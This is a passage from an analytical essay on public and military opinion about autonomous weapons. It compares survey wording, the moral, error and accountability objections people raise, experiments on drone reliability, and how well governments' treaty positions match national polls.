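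| Answers | Support, oppose or not sure | A scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate) |
| Result | In 2020, opponents outnumbered supporters in every country except India | Average below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89 |

The campaign tells people that the weapon raises moral questions before asking for their opinion. The 2026 wording suggests self-defence against an armed enemy and doesn't mention killing. Seven countries were in both surveys, including China, Germany and the United States. Opponents outnumbered supporters in all seven in the campaign's 2020 poll, but in 2026 the average answer was below the midpoint in only one. Wording can't explain the whole difference, because there were five years of war between the surveys and the answer scales differed.

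Even with the milder wording, people in all nine countries liked this use least. They were more willing to let AI identify targets for future air strikes or suggest attacks during combat. Human control can most easily become nominal in these decision-support systems, so the public is least uneasy about the uses where a check on the machine may be most needed.

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, randomly gave Americans different descriptions of autonomous weapons in two experiments to isolate the effect of the description. Respondents were more willing to develop the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when told that doing so would protect American troops.

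Carpenter, whose 2013 survey was Horowitz's starting point, objected to his wording and framing in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Carpenter's survey recorded people's first reactions to a question without context, while Horowitz's recorded their answers after they heard an argument that a government would probably make in a war. In a real debate, they would also hear about airliners and friendly jets that air defences had shot down. Horowitz's results give good reason to doubt that public opposition would survive a threat, but they can't show how a two-sided debate would end.

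### Autonomy, error or accountability

People who oppose these weapons may object to machines killing at all, to the mistakes machines make, or to having no one to hold responsible. Each objection calls for a different restraint. In the 2020 poll, Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons and let them give more than one. The second column below gives the answers as shares of everyone surveyed, so 66% of the 61% who were opposed becomes 40%.

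| Objection | Share of everyone surveyed | Restraint that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines should not be allowed to kill | 40% | Human approval, or a ban on targeting people |
| Nobody would be accountable | 32% | Records of each engagement and a named commander |
| Technical failures | 26% | Testing, reliability standards and limits on use |

In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a hypothetical United Nations-backed operation against insurgents. Making them choose between two drones avoids a weakness of ordinary polls, which may count people who dislike all killing as opponents of autonomy.

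Most people were averse to the autonomous drone at first. But when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target, support rose quickly. Telling them that military leaders would take responsibility for civilian deaths made no clear difference. There was limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

The poll and the experiment can both be right. Even if the 40% with a moral objection never changed their minds, the other 60% could switch to the autonomous drone once it made fewer mistakes. The result on accountability is also less decisive than it looks, because participants may have assumed from the start that a commander would be responsible, or may not have believed the promise.

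Reliability also matters outside the United States. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese participants were more supportive overall.

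Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept the fully autonomous system, but hardly less likely to accept the six military uses taken together. People who saw AI in general as risky were slightly more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it, though a single survey can't confirm this.

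The public and the American officers therefore seem to agree that accuracy is important. A reliability standard would meet that concern without slowing a weapon's reaction, yet "reliable" was one of the words that states removed from the Geneva text in September 2026. But public support for such a standard would not protect human approval for long, because if machines became better than people at telling targets apart, those who oppose autonomous weapons because of errors would have a reason to support them.

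None of these questions is about a gun that shoots only at missiles, or about how many of their own sailors people would risk to keep a person in control. Someone who opposes "killer robots" may accept Phalanx. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban might satisfy many moral objectors while still allowing missile defence, but pollsters would have to ask them to find out.

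### From opinion to policy

Governments often take positions on these weapons that differ from public opinion. In November 2018, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Israel all declined to support treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. A poll the next month found that 74% of South Koreans and 59% of Russians opposed the weapons. Opposition was highest in Türkiye, but in 2026 its government insisted that the Geneva text on control created no new legal standard.

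A poll of this kind measures how many people oppose autonomous weapons, but not how much they care. A voter who dislikes the weapons may still choose a party for its tax policy, so a government can disappoint that voter without losing the vote. Opinion could matter more after a disaster, when people are paying attention, but they may then also be afraid of an enemy and less opposed to the weapons.

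The evidence is thinnest for some of the countries that matter most, including Russia, China and Israel. Bode (2024) notes in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that studies of opinion on these weapons have usually covered one country at a time, mostly Western ones. Ipsos included Russia in its polls from 2017 to 2020, but not in a 27-country poll for Lex International in 2024. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists China and Israel among the countries polled but gives no results. Jungherr and colleagues included China but neither Russia nor Israel. In all three countries, Ipsos' online samples are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and people in China and Russia may not feel free to criticise their armed forces.

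Lushenko, Carpenter, and Galliott and Wyatt surveyed Americans and Australians, and the other military studies that Lushenko cites cover British and South Korean personnel. These countries are all allies, so an American planner can't learn from their officers' answers whether a Chinese or Russian officer would wait for a person to approve a strike. The planner would need to know that before agreeing to wait as well.
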